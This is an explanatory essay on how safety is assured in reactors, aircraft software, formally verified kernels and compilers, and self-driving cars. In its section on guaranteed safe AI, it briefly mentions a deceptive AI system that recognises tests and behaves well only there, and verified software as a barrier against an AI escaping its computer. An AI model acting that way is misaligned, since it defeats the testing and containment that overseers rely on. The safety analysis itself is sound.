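### Why reactors are different

Reactor designers have much less operating experience to learn from than aircraft designers do. Reactors have run for roughly 20,500 reactor-years so far, or about 180 million hours. Airliners fly that many hours in less than two and a half years. Reactors also differ from each other more than airliners do. There are several basic types, each with successive generations, and builders adapt individual plants to local earthquake and flood risks, so a lesson from one plant may not apply to another.

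Nuclear experts often discount Chernobyl and Fukushima because the reactors there were different. Downer replies that if reactors differ that much, years of safe operation at one plant are no evidence about another either. He concludes that nuclear regulators actually depend on tests and models, whereas aviation regulators only appear to. He recommends studying the consequences of a meltdown as well as its probability, and reconsidering whether to build several reactors on one site.

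Reactor operators can still learn from near misses, and the record is long enough for a rough check of the NRC's benchmark for core damage. But it is much too short to test an estimate of one core melt in 100,000 reactor-years for a particular new design, which is the kind of claim Downer doubts.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX was the latest version of an aircraft that had been in service since 1968, so on Downer's account it should have been among the safest new airliners. It entered service in May 2017. One crashed in Indonesia on 29 October 2018 and another in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 346 people in total.

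The MAX had larger engines, which changed how it handled when the nose was high. Boeing wanted it to handle like earlier 737s, so it added a software function called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System). When a sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS moved part of the tail to push the nose down. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. In both crashes that sensor gave false readings, and MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly.

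Boeing had considered what would happen if MCAS activated by mistake. It classified mistaken activation in normal flight as "major", a category of failure that may occur no more than about once per 100,000 flight hours. The FAA's ban on designs in which a single failure can cause a catastrophe therefore did not apply, and Boeing could rely on one sensor.

This classification depended on the assumption that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds. The simulator tests reproduced the movement of the tail, but left out the warnings and conflicting instrument readings that a false sensor signal also causes. In 2012 one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and found the result catastrophic. Boeing later increased the largest single tail movement MCAS could make from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. It also left MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

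After the first crash, the FAA told airlines which procedure pilots should follow. In December 2018 it estimated that, if the design did not change, the MAX would have about 15 fatal crashes over the life of a fleet of 4,800 aircraft. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing revised the software. A committee of the US House of Representatives published the estimate a year later.

Even this estimate was probably too low. If each of the 4,800 aircraft flew for 30 years, 15 crashes would be one per 9,600 aircraft-years. About 350 MAXs were in service that winter, so at that rate the chance of a crash in the three months before the Ethiopian accident was only about 1 per cent. The FAA had assumed that 99 crews out of 100 would respond correctly. By then, two airline crews were known to have faced the fault, both on the aircraft that crashed in Indonesia. The crew that flew it the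 day before the crash had switched off the motor that moved the tail and landed safely. The Ethiopian crew, the third, also switched it off, but they could not move the tail by hand at the speed they were flying.

Boeing had listed the failure, so in this sense it was known, but the company had underestimated how serious it would be, and some of its employees had seen evidence of this. In *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, Downer calls the two crashes avoidable. This distinguishes them from what he now calls "rational accidents", which are caused by well-founded but false beliefs.

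The MAX still shows a weakness in the system Downer describes, which is that an important change can go unnoticed in a stable design. A regulator that relies on similarity to earlier aircraft has to judge which changes are minor, and Downer concedes that no rule can fully define a "light modification". The FAA approved the MAX as a modification of the original 737, and Boeing added MCAS to keep the design familiar.

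The lessons of the first accident came too late to prevent the second. Regulators then grounded the MAX for 20 months, and the revised software compares both sensors and limits how often MCAS can act. Downer blames a change in Boeing's culture, in which managers gained influence over engineers. As further evidence, he cites the 737 MAX that lost a cabin wall panel in January 2024, apparently because workers had not fitted the bolts. His explanation is plausible, but he admits that the sample is small.

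### The A320 recall

On 30 October 2025 a JetBlue Airbus A320 was cruising at 35,000 feet between Cancún and Newark when its nose suddenly dropped. FlightGlobal's *JetBlue A320 lost 100ft altitude in upset that preceded software grounding* reports that 22 people were injured. The autopilot corrected the movement after four or five seconds, according to *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a notice from the BEA, France's accident investigation agency. The agency thinks the drop probably happened as control switched between two of the computers that move the elevators, the surfaces that pitch the nose up or down.

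Four weeks later Airbus told airlines to replace software version L104 on these computers with the previous version, L103+, before the next flight. Its alert, *Removal of ELAC B L104* (Airbus, 2025), described a vulnerability to solar flares that L103+ did not have. In the worst case, the elevators could move by themselves and overload the aircraft's structure.

The recall covered around 6,000 aircraft, about half of the A320 family in service, according to *Single Event Upset*, an article from SIDC, a Belgian space-weather centre. By 1 December, fewer than 100 were still waiting for the change. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) explains that the US order applied to 2,007 aircraft, but only about 550 were likely to need work, which would take about three hours each.

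Regulators confirmed the incident, the affected computer and the worst case, but not that the Sun played a role. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), the current European order, calls a malfunction of the computer a "possible contributing factor" and does not mention radiation. Both solar particles and cosmic rays from elsewhere can flip a stored 0 to a 1 or the reverse, but SIDC points out that no solar particle storm was in progress on 30 October, so a cosmic ray is more plausible.

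Engineers have long known about flipped bits. The software engineer Dewi Daniels, in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (2026), points to existing guidance on them from both regulators. When he worked on the landing gear software of the Airbus A380 in the early 2000s, his team kept three copies of all critical data so the program could detect and repair a damaged one. He suspects that L104 included a new function without enough protection of this kind, and that the other computers did not check its output. This is a guess, because Airbus has not published the details.

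If Daniels is right, the whole industry knew of the general danger, but the people responsible for L104 missed or underestimated it in their own program. The error would then have been avoidable, and so not an epistemic accident. According to FlightGlobal's *A320 grounding linked to software update*, L104 was a safety improvement meant to help prevent loss of control. As at Flixborough, a later change added a danger that the original design did not have.

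The recall otherwise supports Downer's account rather well. Airbus and the regulators acted on one incident in which nobody died, and they could return to an earlier version with a long service record. They also acted before they were sure of the cause. According to SIDC, Airbus had simulated several possible causes and ruled out all except radiation. This process of elimination is sound only if the true cause was among those Airbus considered, and the US investigation was still open in May 2026.

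## Formal proof since 2006: what it covers

Testers and accident investigators find faults one at a time, but a mathematical proof applies to all possible inputs at once, so engineers can use one to rule out every fault of a given kind before a program enters service. They have done this for small programs since the 1960s. In 2006 the French computer scientist Xavier Leroy published a proof of the part of a compiler that produces machine code, and in 2009 an Australian team published one for the core of an operating system. Both programs are large enough to be useful, and other researchers have since looked hard for faults in software of this kind.

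### From samples to all inputs

*seL4*, the Australian team's paper named after their operating-system kernel, gives the example of a small program that takes two whole numbers, x and y. If x is less than y, the program divides x by y; otherwise, it divides y by x. Testing it with x = 4 and y = 2, then with x = 8 and y = 16, runs every line and both outcomes of the decision. But the program still divides by zero if x is 0 and y is −1, or x is −1 and y is 0.

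To prove this program correct, an engineer would have to show that y is never zero when the program divides by it. She knows only that x is less than y, which allows x to be −1 and y to be 0. The proof fails at that step, which leads her to the fault.

Suppose she adds checks for zero. She still can't complete the proof, because C also requires the result to fit in the space available. The lowest 32-bit number is −2,147,483,648, and dividing it by −1 gives a result one higher than the highest 32-bit number. The team's paper uses this example to show how testers miss faults, but it counts only the two divisions by zero and omits this third fault. Once she has dealt with this too, her proof covers every possible pair of inputs, which would take centuries to test one by one.

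For a program that runs indefinitely, engineers look for a condition that holds at the start and show that every possible step preserves it. The condition then holds after any number of steps. In the earlier example, a counter overflows on run 65,536. Testers who stop one run too soon see nothing wrong, but an engineer trying to prove that the counter always equals the number of runs would find the overflow without running the program.

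### The seL4 kernel

A kernel is the part of an operating system that has full control of the hardware, so a fault in it can damage everything else on the computer. The seL4 team kept its kernel small, at 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly. They wrote a specification of what each kernel operation should do and proved that the C code never does anything the specification does not allow.

The team worked in two stages, with a more detailed specification in between. At each stage, they showed that every step the detailed version can take has a matching step in the simpler version. A program called Isabelle/HOL checked the reasoning. If their assumptions hold, the kernel will never crash, read outside an array or fail to return from a call, even if other programs on the computer are malicious.

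The proof covers 7,500 lines of C. It is 200,000 lines long, about 27 for each line of code, and took about 20 person-years. Nearly half of that effort went into tools and methods that other projects could reuse. The team expected a second kernel to take about eight person-years including the proof, twice their estimate for a conventional kernel without a proof.

The work uncovered 160 bugs in the C code, of which testing and other checks had found only 16. It also led to about 500 changes in the two specifications, roughly half of them related to bugs in the design. Later changes to the code can take a lot of work. One modification to less than 5 per cent of the code violated conditions that the rest of the proof relied on, and repairing the proof took about a person-year.

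The original proof assumed that the compiler was correct. The team later removed this assumption on some types of processor by proving that the machine code matches the C, as Klein, Andronick and colleagues describe in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*. The project's page *What the Proofs Assume* lists what remains:

| Assumption | How it could be wrong |
|---|---|
| The assembly code is correct | People have reviewed it, but the proof does not cover it |
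| The start-up code leaves the kernel in a proper state | The proof begins once the kernel is running |
| The hardware works as the model predicts | A chip may be faulty, or a cosmic ray may change the memory |
| The assembly code manages the processor's caches properly | The model leaves the caches out |
| Memory behaves normally while the kernel runs | The developers listed the necessary conditions by hand and may have missed one |
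| Other devices do not overwrite the kernel | Some devices can write to memory directly |
| The model includes every way that secrets can leak (for the secrecy proof only) | The developers know that it does not |

The assumption about normal memory raises the problem of completeness again. The developers proved every condition they listed, but the proof did not require the list to be complete, and they ask readers to trust that it is.

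Even so, checking seven assumptions is far easier than searching thousands of lines of code for unknown faults. seL4 is probably the best counterexample to the claim that every complex system has unknown failure modes, if "failure" means that the C code departs from its specification. It is also much smaller than most operating systems.

### Random tests of compilers

A compiler translates a program into instructions for the processor, so a fault in the compiler can make a correct program give wrong results. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes three years of testing compilers with random programs. The testers generate each program with a tool called Csmith, translate it with several compilers, run the translated versions and compare the outputs. If one compiler's version gives a different output from the majority, that compiler is probably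 wrong. Csmith has to avoid 191 kinds of operation for which the C standard does not define a result, because programs that use them can give different outputs even when every compiler is correct.

"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" reports more than 325 bugs. Every compiler tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. One version of the widely used compiler GCC mistranslated a comparison, so the resulting program treated 1 as greater than 255.

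The vote among compilers would fail if most of them made the same mistake. Knight and Leveson's 27 programs gave good reason to worry about this, but Yang and colleagues never saw even two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong answer. They suspect this is because compilers represent programs internally in very different ways. Independent failures therefore seem easier to achieve for some kinds of software than for others.

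Leroy's compiler, CompCert, had both verified and unverified parts, so the tests could compare them. Csmith found six bugs that produced wrong code in the unverified front end, which reads the source program. Two more arose because CompCert's description of one processor omitted a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. The compiler generated instructions that the processor could not represent, and the assembler, a separate program, rejected them. The testers found no wrong-code bugs in the middle part, where CompCert improves the code, although every other compiler they tested had such bugs there.

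CompCert's main developer then extended the proof to more of the front end. By early 2011, Csmith had tested the development version for about six processor-years without finding any wrong code. By the 3/T rule, that record alone would support an upper limit on the error rate of about one per two processor-years of such tests.

The testing record may also make the compiler look more reliable than it is. Livinskii, Babokin and Regehr (2020) point out that Csmith had apparently stopped finding bugs in GCC and another compiler, LLVM, when other methods found many more, because Csmith never generated the programs that would have triggered them. CompCert's proof covers those programs too. The proof does not guarantee that the compiler will always produce code, and a comment on Regehr's *Trust, But Verify* reports that Csmith later found cases in which CompCert stopped with an internal error. Such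 a failure is a nuisance, but it is much safer than producing wrong code without warning.

### Sixteen bugs in verified systems

A distributed system runs on several computers that keep copies of the same data, so that it can carry on if one of them fails. The rules for keeping the copies consistent are notoriously hard to program. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three research systems whose developers had proved that they followed such rules: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. They found 16 bugs:

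| Where | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code linking the verified part to the network, disk and operating system | 11 | Verdi's developers assumed that a request always arrives in one piece, and the server crashed when it did not |
| Specifications and checks | 2 | IronFleet's specification did not require the system to carry out each request only once |
| Verification tools | 3 | If the proving program crashed, IronFleet's build tool reported that the software had passed |

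None of the bugs were in the verified rules, although the researchers spent more than eight months looking for bugs there. They found that even mature unverified systems had many bugs in their rules.

IronFleet discarded duplicate requests, but its specification did not require this. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to disable the feature, and the program still passed verification. If a bank used such a program, a customer's withdrawal might go through twice. IronFleet's developers did not consider the omission a bug because they understood the intended guarantee differently, and the proof could not show which side was right.

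The faulty build tool would have approved any program, even one containing an obviously false claim. The researchers discovered this because the proving program came with incompatible libraries and crashed on startup.

Three research prototypes are a small sample, but their bugs were in the specifications, linking code and auxiliary tools, which typically came to only a few hundred lines. IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified components, had no bugs in its linking code. The researchers wrote tests for these unverified parts that detect 13 of the 16 bugs, so a proof can also help testers decide where to look.

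### Outside the model

Spectre, a processor flaw disclosed in January 2018, shows that a program can meet its specification and still leak secrets. Modern processors save time by predicting what a program will do next and starting on it early. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the result.

Suppose a program checks that a requested position lies inside a list before reading the entry there. An attacker requests a position outside the list. Before the check finishes, the processor predicts that it will succeed, reads a secret stored at that position and uses the secret to choose another piece of memory to fetch. When the check fails, the processor discards the results, but the fetched piece stays in the cache, a small, fast memory. The attacker then times reads of several pieces of memory. The fastest read shows which piece the processor fetched, which reveals the secret.

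A proof that the program never returns an entry from outside the list is still valid. The secrecy proof for seL4 likewise covers only the leaks in its model, and seL4's developers say the model leaves out timing. Engineers had long known that timing can reveal secrets, but processors had been guessing in this way for about two decades before anyone published the attack.

A specification may also fit one setting but not another. The US National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) gives the example of the Ariane 4 rocket's guidance software, which was dependable until engineers reused it in the Ariane 5, where the assumptions about its surroundings no longer held, and the new rocket was lost. After the Warsaw overrun, in which the A320's software followed its requirements, *A Direct Path to Dependable Software* recommended stating requirements in terms of what matters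 in the world. If engineers write "the aircraft is on the ground" instead of specifying signals from the wheels, somebody is more likely to ask whether the two can differ. That seems right, though somebody still has to identify the conditions, such as a wet runway, in which they do.

Engineers can prove properties of particular programs despite Rice's theorem, proved in 1953, which some people argue makes the effort hopeless. According to the theorem, no single procedure can decide for every possible program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. For example, no procedure can tell for every program whether it will eventually stop. But engineers need to know only about the program they are building, and they can write it in a way that makes a proof feasible. The *seL4* team proved that every call to their kernel finishes. An automatic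 checker can also reject any program it cannot prove safe, although it will reject some good ones too. The claim that a specification fits the world is not mathematical, so it cannot be proved mathematically, and this is a bigger obstacle than Rice's theorem.

### When the argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula for doubt about a safety argument itself. Let $X$ be the catastrophe and $A$ the event that the argument is sound. The total risk is

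$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A)$$

A report that puts the risk at one in a billion gives only $P(X \mid A)$. Suppose the argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and that if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a one in 1,000 chance of happening. Then

$$P(X) = 10^{-9} \times 0.999 + 10^{-3} \times 10^{-3} \approx 10^{-6}$$

The total is about one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. The chance of a flaw would have to be one in a million to bring that part down to one in a billion.

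A flaw rate of one in 1,000 is, if anything, too low. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, they would retract between one paper in 1,000 and one in 100. Hospital staff, who have good reason to be careful, get the dose wrong in about 1 to 2 per cent of cases. The risk if the argument is flawed is much harder to estimate, and the overall risk is nearly proportional to it.

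Doubt about an argument could lower the estimated risk as well as raise it. But when the claimed risk is one in a billion, almost any other figure is higher. If the claimed risk were 10 per cent, the same doubt would hardly matter.

An argument can fail because its theory, its model or its calculations are wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of error is one in 10,000 for the theory, one in 100 for the model and one in 100 for the calculations. The argument then has about a 2 per cent chance of being flawed. If machine checking makes the chance of a calculation error negligible, the total falls to about 1 per cent, nearly all of it from the model. Formal proof is good evidence for what Littlewood and Strigini call the probability of perfection, but it cannot raise that probability above the chance that the model and specification are right.

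A second argument can help more. If two arguments each have an independent one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, both are flawed only one time in a million, and the total risk in the example falls to about two in a billion. But two teams of analysts may make the same mistake, just as Knight and Leveson's programmers did.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose that developers of potentially dangerous AI systems should provide quantitative guarantees of safety. They argue that testers can miss serious failures, and that a deceptive system might recognise a test and behave well only there. Their proposal has three parts:

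- A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier shows that the system meets the specification if the world model is right, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it will not.

For an AI system that translates programs from one language into another, the specification would require the new program to do the same as the old one and to have no security holes of certain kinds. The world model would describe the possible inputs and what an attacker can do. The verifier can check each translated program instead of analyzing the AI system. For an AI system that gives medical advice, the world model would have to describe the human body, which is much harder.

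Dalrymple and colleagues reply to the objection that the world is too complicated to model. A world model can include its own uncertainty, they say. If it has at most a probability $\epsilon$ of being wrong at each step, a guarantee over $n$ steps still holds with probability at least

$$(1-\epsilon)^n$$

This is a sensible way to state the guarantee, but the guarantee can weaken quickly. If each step has a one in 10,000 chance of an error, the chance of having had no error is about 90 per cent after 1,000 steps and 37 per cent after 10,000, which takes less than three hours at one step per second.

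They also argue that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This is less convincing, because a planner needs to find only one course of action that works and can correct it as it goes, while a verifier has to cover every harmful effect the system might have. They are right to add that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that it is better to state them. That is a good reason to write a world model, but it does not show that the model will be accurate enough for a guarantee.

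People are especially difficult to include because an accurate model of human behaviour would itself be a very advanced AI system. The proposal is therefore to specify a range of things people might do and require safety in every case. Someone may still do something outside the range if it is too narrow, but a very wide range may cause the verifier to reject almost every useful action.

Writing the specification raises similar problems, since nobody has a precise definition of "harm" that works in every situation. An easily measured substitute may stop matching real harm once a capable system starts optimising for it. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that most other approaches also need such definitions, and that AI systems could help to write and criticise them. They suggest starting with narrower tasks, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Even there, engineers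 could not work out which molecules are toxic from a perfect theory of physics alone, because toxicity depends on facts about human cells.

The labor that proofs require may be the easiest problem to solve. AI systems can search for proofs, and people then need to trust only the checker, which may be a few hundred lines long. If that works well, a proof like seL4's could take far less than 20 person-years, but getting the specification right would be no easier.

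The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a programme called Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple led at first. The programme has since narrowed its targets, and ARIA has cancelled a planned part on a general-purpose system, a change it calls "a strategic pivot". In November 2025 ARIA (2025) explained why it now favoured verified software for critical infrastructure such as power grids and air traffic control. It expected AI to change society sooner than it had thought, wanted results earlier, and noted that engineers get feedback much faster in information technology. In 2026 ARIA said the first applications would probably be in cybersecurity and microelectronics. The programme's new director, Ammann, sets out the revised plan in *Safeguarded AI*.

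This moves the programme away from modelling human bodies and societies and towards work like seL4, where engineers can write down most of what matters. Verified software could make it harder for an AI system to break into a power grid or escape from the computer it runs on, even if nobody can prove anything about the AI system itself.

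## Self-driving cars since 2016: hazards nobody has listed

The seL4 team could write down almost everything its kernel should do, but nobody can do this for a car that drives itself on public roads. Even "stop at a stop sign" has complications, as Philip Koopman, an American engineer who has worked on self-driving cars for about 30 years, explains in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*. At a sign on a fixed post, a driver should stop and then go. If a road worker is holding the sign, the driver should wait until the worker turns it round. Koopman also asks what a car should do about a student with a stop sign printed on a T-shirt.

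Developers therefore use machine learning, in which a computer adjusts a very large set of numbers until the program's output fits recorded examples. Koopman and Wagner (2016) point out in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation* that the requirements are then implicit in the training data. An engineer can specify that the car must not hit pedestrians, but no document defines what a pedestrian looks like to a camera. Koopman's team tested a program that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included no rain and no construction zones.

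Aviation's coverage tests would not reveal such a gap, because the car's behaviour depends mostly on the learned numbers.

### ISO 21448

The car industry's older safety standard, ISO 26262, defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, according to *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024). The standard deals with malfunctions, such as a dead sensor. But a self-driving car can crash with every part working as designed, much as the Mars Polar Lander did. For example, the car's software may mistake a white lorry for bright sky even when the camera is working perfectly.

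ISO 21448 covers hazards of this second kind. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, describe it as a framework for arguing that a function's limitations do not create unreasonable risk. It sorts driving scenarios into four areas:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | The car follows a lane on a dry road | Low sun dazzles the camera |
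| Unknown | The car meets a strange vehicle nobody tested and avoids it anyway | The car meets a strange vehicle nobody tested and does not detect it |

Developers have to shrink both hazardous areas. If a scenario is known, they can improve the software or keep the car out of it. They first have to find the unknown ones, using analysis, simulations with random variations and long road tests. Each discovery moves a scenario into the top row.

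The standard lets the developer decide what risk is acceptable, often by comparison with human drivers, and derive a target from it, such as a number of miles without a hazardous event. It does not require proof that the unknown hazardous area is empty. Road tests, simulations and monitoring after release can all count as evidence. This is sensible, but testers may stop finding new hazards only because their tests are too narrow, as Csmith's were. As with flight software, the lower the acceptable risk, the more testing is needed to show that the target has been met.

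### 275 million miles

In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles driven in the United States. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to go without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that they were no worse:

$$n = \frac{\ln(1-0.95)}{\ln(1-1.09\times 10^{-8})} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

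This is the 3/T bound with miles in place of hours. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would need 12.5 years to cover the required distance. Even a car ten times safer than a human driver would have only a 74 per cent chance of covering it without a fatality.

Other claims require very different distances:

| What the test should show | Miles needed |
|---|---|
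| Injury rate no worse than human drivers', after no injuries | 3.9 million |
| Death rate no worse, after no deaths | 275 million |
| Death rate no worse, after one death | 435 million |
| Death rate lower than human drivers', if it really is 20 per cent lower | 5 billion |
| Death rate to within 20 per cent, if it equals human drivers' | 8.8 billion |

Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so researchers can estimate the injury rate much sooner. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not demonstrate a low death rate by test-driving before they sold the cars.

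### Waymo's record

When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's 55 self-driving cars had covered about 1.3 million miles. Waymo, the company that grew out of that project, passed 100 million in July 2025 and was adding about 2 million a week that autumn. The Independent's *Waymo under investigation after report self-driving taxis didn't stop for school bus* (2025) takes these figures from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. At that pace, Waymo would have reached about 240 million miles by mid-November 2026, but the true figure is probably higher because its fleet has grown.

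At the 2013 rate, 240 million miles of human driving would result in about 2.6 deaths. Cars no safer than human drivers would still have a 7 per cent chance of driving that far without a death. Waymo's mileage is therefore only just approaching the point where even a record with no deaths could support the claim that its cars are safer, and a single death would raise the mileage needed to 435 million. The human rate counts every road death, whoever was to blame, so a fair comparison would have to count deaths involving Waymo's cars in the same way.

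The evidence on injuries is much stronger. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports Waymo's claim that it has 82 per cent fewer crashes with injuries and 95 per cent fewer serious crashes than human drivers. As a rough illustration, human drivers would have about 185 reported injuries in 240 million miles. An 82 per cent reduction would leave 33, and luck could not plausibly explain a gap that large.

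The choice of comparison matters more here than luck. Koopman (2025) warns in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that the human crash rate varies greatly with circumstances and is hard to determine. Waymo also calculates its own figures. An outside analysis of federal data, the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026), found that Waymo's crashes per million miles were falling, although its accidents in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as it added cars. This is evidence of improvement, but it does not compare Waymo with human drivers.

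On 23 January 2026, a child ran into the road from behind a double-parked car near a school in Santa Monica. A Waymo braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before hitting her, causing minor injuries. Waymo said that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 miles per hour (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*). But Waymo compared its car with a human driver in the same situation, which leaves open whether a careful driver would have been going more slowly outside a school at drop-off time. NHTSA is investigating that question.

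### Prior confidence and new versions

Developers can have evidence of a self-driving car's safety besides road tests. For example, the car may have a simple safety monitor, separate from the learned software, that can stop the car and that engineers can check by conventional methods. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses conservative Bayesian inference to combine such evidence with test mileage.

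In their example, an assessor is 90 per cent confident before the road test that the car's death rate is at most a hundredth of the human rate. In the worst case for her, the car is otherwise just slightly worse than human drivers. To become 95 per cent confident that it is no worse, she needs odds of 19 to 1. If $p$ is the human death rate per mile, $n$ miles without a death give her those odds when

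$$\frac{0.9}{0.1} \times e^{(p - p/100)\,n} = 19$$

which happens after 69 million miles, a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's figure. If she starts with only 10 per cent confidence, she needs 476 million. As with other software, most of the case for the shorter test depends on her starting belief.

Suppose the developer updates the software after the old version has driven its 69 million miles. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the new version needs no further testing. If she is 99 per cent sure, it needs another 19 million miles, and if she is 80 per cent sure, about 170 million. The same calculation applies to a move to a new city. At 2 million miles a week, even 19 million would take more than two months, and the developer may have released another version by then.

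A safety monitor can fail by stopping the car needlessly or by not stopping it when it should. Salako and Muhammad show that if the log records only that the monitor failed, and not in which way, an assessor may reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when she tries to be cautious.

### The heavy tail

Koopman argues that finding hazards on the road and fixing them one at a time may never make a self-driving car safe enough. Rare hazards may be so numerous that together they matter as much as the common ones, a pattern statisticians call a heavy-tailed distribution.

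Suppose that ten common hazards each cause a dangerous event once in 100,000 hours, and that 100,000 rare hazards each cause one once in a billion hours. The two groups add the same risk per hour:

$$10 \times 10^{-5} = 100{,}000 \times 10^{-9} = 10^{-4}$$

A fleet that drives 10 million hours a year will meet each of the ten common hazards about 100 times, so engineers should soon find them all. The rare hazards will also cause about 1,000 events a year, nearly all of them different. Even if engineers perfectly fix every hazard that appears, they will remove only 1 per cent of the rare hazards each year. At that pace, halving the risk from them would take about 69 years.

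Downer's explanation of airline safety depends on lessons that prevent the next accident. In this example, a lesson would prevent very little, because the same rare hazard would not have affected the fleet again for about a century.

The argument is weaker if one change can deal with many hazards at once. A car that slows down whenever its software is unsure could survive situations that nobody has listed. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), a short post by Koopman, recommends that cars detect when they meet a surprise. Detecting surprises is difficult because learned software tends to be overconfident in those situations. Training on one strange vehicle may also help with others. Waymo's falling crash rate suggests that its improvements carry over to some extent, at least for ordinary crashes.

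How heavy the tail is remains an empirical question. Koopman thinks developers are at least a decade away from catching enough of these rare cases, if they can do it at all. But he also defines an edge case as anything the training data under-represents, and says any mistake without an equipment fault must involve one. Under that definition, a list of mistakes cannot show whether rare situations caused them.

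### Types seen once

A log of past events provides a better test. Suppose engineers sort 1,000 events into types and find that 40 of the events belong to a type that appears only once. The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, puts the chance that the next event will be of a new type at

$$\frac{40}{1{,}000} = 4\%$$

Of the 1,000 events in the log, 40 are of a type that appears only once. Each of those 40 would have been new to someone who had seen the other 999. The next event will follow 1,000 events instead of 999, so the chance that its type is new is also about 4%.

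If the fleet drove 10 million miles to collect this log, new types of hazard appear about once every 250,000 miles. This figure estimates the combined rate of all the types missing from the list, which a hazard analysis cannot estimate. In the heavy-tail example, about half of the first year's events would be of a type seen only once. If engineers then fixed the ten common hazards, that share would rise to about 99 per cent, and they would know that the distribution of hazards had a heavy tail.

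The estimate measures how often new types of event appear, but the 4 per cent may include the deadliest events. Engineers also have to start the estimate again after a major software change or a move to a snowy city. The result depends on how finely they sort events. If "passed a stopped school bus" is one type, a second such event isn't new, but it may count as new if they sort by cause.

### School buses

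In the United States, drivers must normally stop for a school bus with flashing red lights. In autumn 2025 some Waymo cars stopped for such buses and then drove on while the lights were still flashing. Waymo's account is in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

Waymo's software already had a feature that moved the car out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A new version dated 20 August changed how the software predicted the movements of other road users. As a result, it sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car moved off. Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, and engineers found the cause in October. The company updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November and filed the recall in December. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

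Waymo's cars had driven over 100 million miles before this version came out, and that record did not reveal the fault. The danger came with an update, as it did with the A320's L104 software.

After the correction, Waymo cars in Austin, Texas, had committed at least four more violations by late January, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. One later case had a different cause. On 12 January a Waymo stopped for a bus in Austin and sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past while children were boarding. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the federal accident investigators, adds that five other vehicles passed the bus.

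In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked, because most of the reported incidents had happened after the update. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports Waymo's reply that it had received no citations since March. That is encouraging, although the period includes the summer holidays. Waymo has also said that it does better around school buses than human drivers, who committed over 10,000 violations a year in Austin. Human drivers also meet far more school buses there, so the totals alone do not show whether Waymo does better.

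A stopped school bus is a known hazard. But when the new version went into service, Waymo's analysis apparently did not include this particular failure, in which the software treated a properly stopped car as an obstruction. Whether a scenario counts as known under ISO 21448 therefore depends on how narrowly the developer describes it.

### The power cut

Remote assistants are meant to handle situations that the software cannot, including ones nobody has listed. Koopman thinks robotaxis could not yet operate generally without them. But they can become a source of common-cause failure if many cars need help at the same time.

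In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco darkened traffic lights, and Waymo cars stopped in the streets. Waymo said its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from an assistant. So many cars sent requests at once that the answers came late. The company suspended its service during the outage and said it would give the cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed with fewer requests.

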